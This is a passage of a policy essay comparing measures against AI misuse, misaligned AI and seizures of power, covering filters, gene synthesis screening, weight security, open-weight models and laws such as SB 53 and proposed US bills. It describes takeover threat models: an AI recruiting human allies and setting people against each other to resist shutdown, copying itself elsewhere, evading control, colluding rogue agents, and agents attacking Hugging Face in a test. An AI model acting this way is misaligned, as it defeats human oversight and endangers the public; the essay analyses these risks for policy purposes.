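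In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government took drastic steps to shut AI down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power. People who had spent years preparing to stop a coup might resist the shutdown.

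### Which measures help against which threat

Refusals, filters and customer checks are aimed at users, and they are expensive. Amodei says Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, so a competitor could save money by leaving them out. He therefore expects the law will eventually have to require something like them.

Gene synthesis screening is also aimed at users, but at a later step on the path to harm. Companies that make custom DNA check what a customer has ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. When Amodei wrote, no US federal rule required these checks. Screening may also partly defend against an AI system acting alone, since the system would have to order materials from somebody.

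In August 2026, RAND published nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including restricting access to the riskiest biological data and software, making materials harder to get, and looking for signs of misuse (Owens 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Restrictions could slow medical research, so Steph Guerra, who led the RAND report, proposes tiers of access that let legitimate scientists use the sensitive data. The report also treats public health preparations as a deterrent, because an attacker gains less if doctors can contain the outbreak. Such preparations might discourage a state or a calculating terrorist group, but probably not a disturbed loner.

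Alignment training and oversight of internal systems target the model. Oversight is getting harder because developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors, warns that people may struggle to understand and verify this kind of oversight. It calls for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested.

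Securing a model's weights (its parameters) helps against both threats. It keeps thieves from running the model without safeguards and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported in January that experts it convened thought many laboratories' security was still closer to that of a university or a start-up.

Christiano has another reason to care about security. A company whose model was behaving dangerously might not dare to slow down if China could steal the model and carry on. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now."

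Monitoring and incident reporting also help against both threats, although the overlap is smaller than Ngo suggests in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines whether methods for investigating human hackers would work on an AI agent outside anyone's control. Investigators normally map a hacker's contacts and infer a motive from ideology or money. An AI agent has no such contacts, and its motive depends on training that outsiders may not be able to see. It might also acquire the resources it needs within hours, which would leave little time to investigate.

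Most of these measures do little against a coup by the leaders of an AI company or a government, though a model's refusals may hinder them slightly. If the model refused to help plan a coup, a chief executive would need a version without safeguards, and the company could require several people to approve the use of that version.

| Measure | Attack by an outside user | Misaligned model | Seizure of power by the owners |
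|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Strong, unless the user gets around them | Weak | Weak, because owners can remove them |
| Customer checks | Strong against strangers | None | None |
| Gene synthesis screening | Strong against biological attacks | Some | Weak against a state |
| Alignment training | Depends on whose wishes the model follows | Strong if it works | May help the owners |
| Oversight of internal systems | Weak | Strong | Strong only if outsiders take part |
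| Secure weights | Strong | Some | Weak |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Strong | Strong if the monitor is reliable | Strong only if outsiders see the results |
| Resilience | Varies by weapon | Some | Weak |

Resilience includes rapid software repairs, vaccines, and engineers who can still run a power grid by hand. Casper and Mindermann made it one of four main research areas in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so part of the problem is that companies don't use those methods.

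The case for putting resilience first is strongest for cyberattacks, as the PHP repairs suggest. Amodei doubts that resilience can do as much in biology, where governments would have to detect a disease and organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people while it spread. Resilience might only delay an AI system that was trying to take over, since the system could adapt to each defence.

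### The dispute over open-weight models

Policies for addressing these threats conflict most sharply over open-weight models. People who fear terrorists have good reason to keep capable models closed, since safeguards on open ones are easy to remove, while those who fear a dictator or an overly powerful company have reason to want capable models to be widely available.

Restrictions on closed models protect the public only until open-weight models catch up. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models three to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the capability. Anthropic restricted biology questions when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. If the same lag applied to biology, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between September 2026 and June 2027. Restrictions on closed models are still worth having because governments can use those months to prepare.

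Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and day-to-day operations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, open models are likely to cause many of the dangers short of extinction, because these models are effective, free and less closely examined than those of the leading companies.

Juelich also co-wrote a paper that Harvard's Belfer Center published in October. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that such an attack has happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments contributed to it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong, which is more than most warnings about terrorism offer. Including distributors is useful because websites that host copies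 of released models can still decide which ones to offer.

A developer can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. According to Casper and Mindermann, careful filtering of training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this by removing cyberattack material during the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

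The filtering raised the share of the test that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but it removed only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model. Anyone can now download a model that is much better at hacking than Moonshot's last one. Hacking may be an unusually hard skill to filter out, because a model that can find and repair faults in software has learned most of what it needs to exploit them. Filtering might work better for specialised biology, which a model doesn't learn from ordinary programming.

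Moonshot seems to have stayed competitive despite the filtering. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December. That weakens the argument that safety measures make an open model uncompetitive.

The security blogger ekr (2026) argues that people need both hosted and open-weight models from developers they can trust. Customers who use a hosted model have to send it their data and rely on the company's honesty. Those who run a model themselves avoid this, but the model may still behave maliciously if its developer trained it to. If trustworthy developers released no open models, people who wanted one would have to get it elsewhere. Defenders such as hospitals and small software projects may also be unable to afford the best closed models or unwilling to reveal their weaknesses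 to a foreign company.

Open weights are a less convincing remedy for concentrated power. A citizen who downloads a model can run a few copies, while a government or large company can run millions. Access to the model gives people knowledge and may help researchers find hidden loyalties or other faults in it, but it doesn't give citizens comparable power.

People who put AI takeover first mainly ask how capable a model is. A weak misaligned model on a laptop is a nuisance, but releasing the weights of a model that could resist shutdown and copy itself would give up the best chance of containing it. A rule that depends on capability would therefore make more sense than a general ban on releasing weights. Casper and Mindermann recommend that developers retrain a model for harm before releasing it, to find out how dangerous it could become.

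### How laws cover both threats

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines misuse and loss of control in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The law applies the term to a foreseeable and material risk that a leading model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

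- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Weapons help is misuse, and evading control is loss of control. The middle item covers both an agent that a criminal sends out with one instruction and an agent that acts on its own, so investigators don't need to establish who wanted the harm. Read literally, it leaves out a cyberattack that a human supervises throughout. The definition also leaves out help with ordinary bombs. It would cover a coup carried out with obedient AI only if the plotters used one of the listed methods.

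The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike California's definition, this one doesn't require a minimum number of casualties. Including manipulation brings the code somewhat closer to addressing the fear that people will use AI to seize power, because a government or company could use AI to influence millions of people.

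The incidents of summer 2026 gave loss of control a larger role in Washington's policy debate. In July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). These controls would help with a model running on the developer's own computers, but not with copies that had escaped or that other people had downloaded.

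In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. It asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws. The same month, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" as a reason to legislate.

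*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that Congress had before it by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The position on state laws is a change from July, when the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

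| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability and possible limits on the pace of development |

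Requiring approval before release is well suited to preventing misuse, because outside users can't misuse a model until they have access to it. But approval can come too late to prevent loss of control, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act would address this by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It would also let the government require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. This comes closest to what Christiano wants.

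The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule clearly fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits misuse less well. A terrorist who uses a model intends the harm even if the developer doesn't, so a court would have to decide whose intention counted.

People who mainly fear a seizure of power have reason both to support and to oppose the draft. Government evaluators inside a company could make it harder for its leaders to give a model a secret loyalty. But the draft would also let the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire, block a model's release. Neither provision would stop a president who wanted obedient AI for himself, and he might have releases blocked at companies that refused to supply it.

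Amodei argued in January for starting with transparency laws such as SB 53 and adding stronger rules if strong evidence of danger appeared. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's caution about costly rules may partly explain the draft, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. By Amodei's own test, the case for stronger rules depends largely on whether the events of the summer count as strong evidence of danger.

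The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, when more than half of Christiano's three years would be over. For someone who expects the slower change that Kapoor and colleagues describe, 18 months may be a reasonable amount of time to hire evaluators and write good standards.
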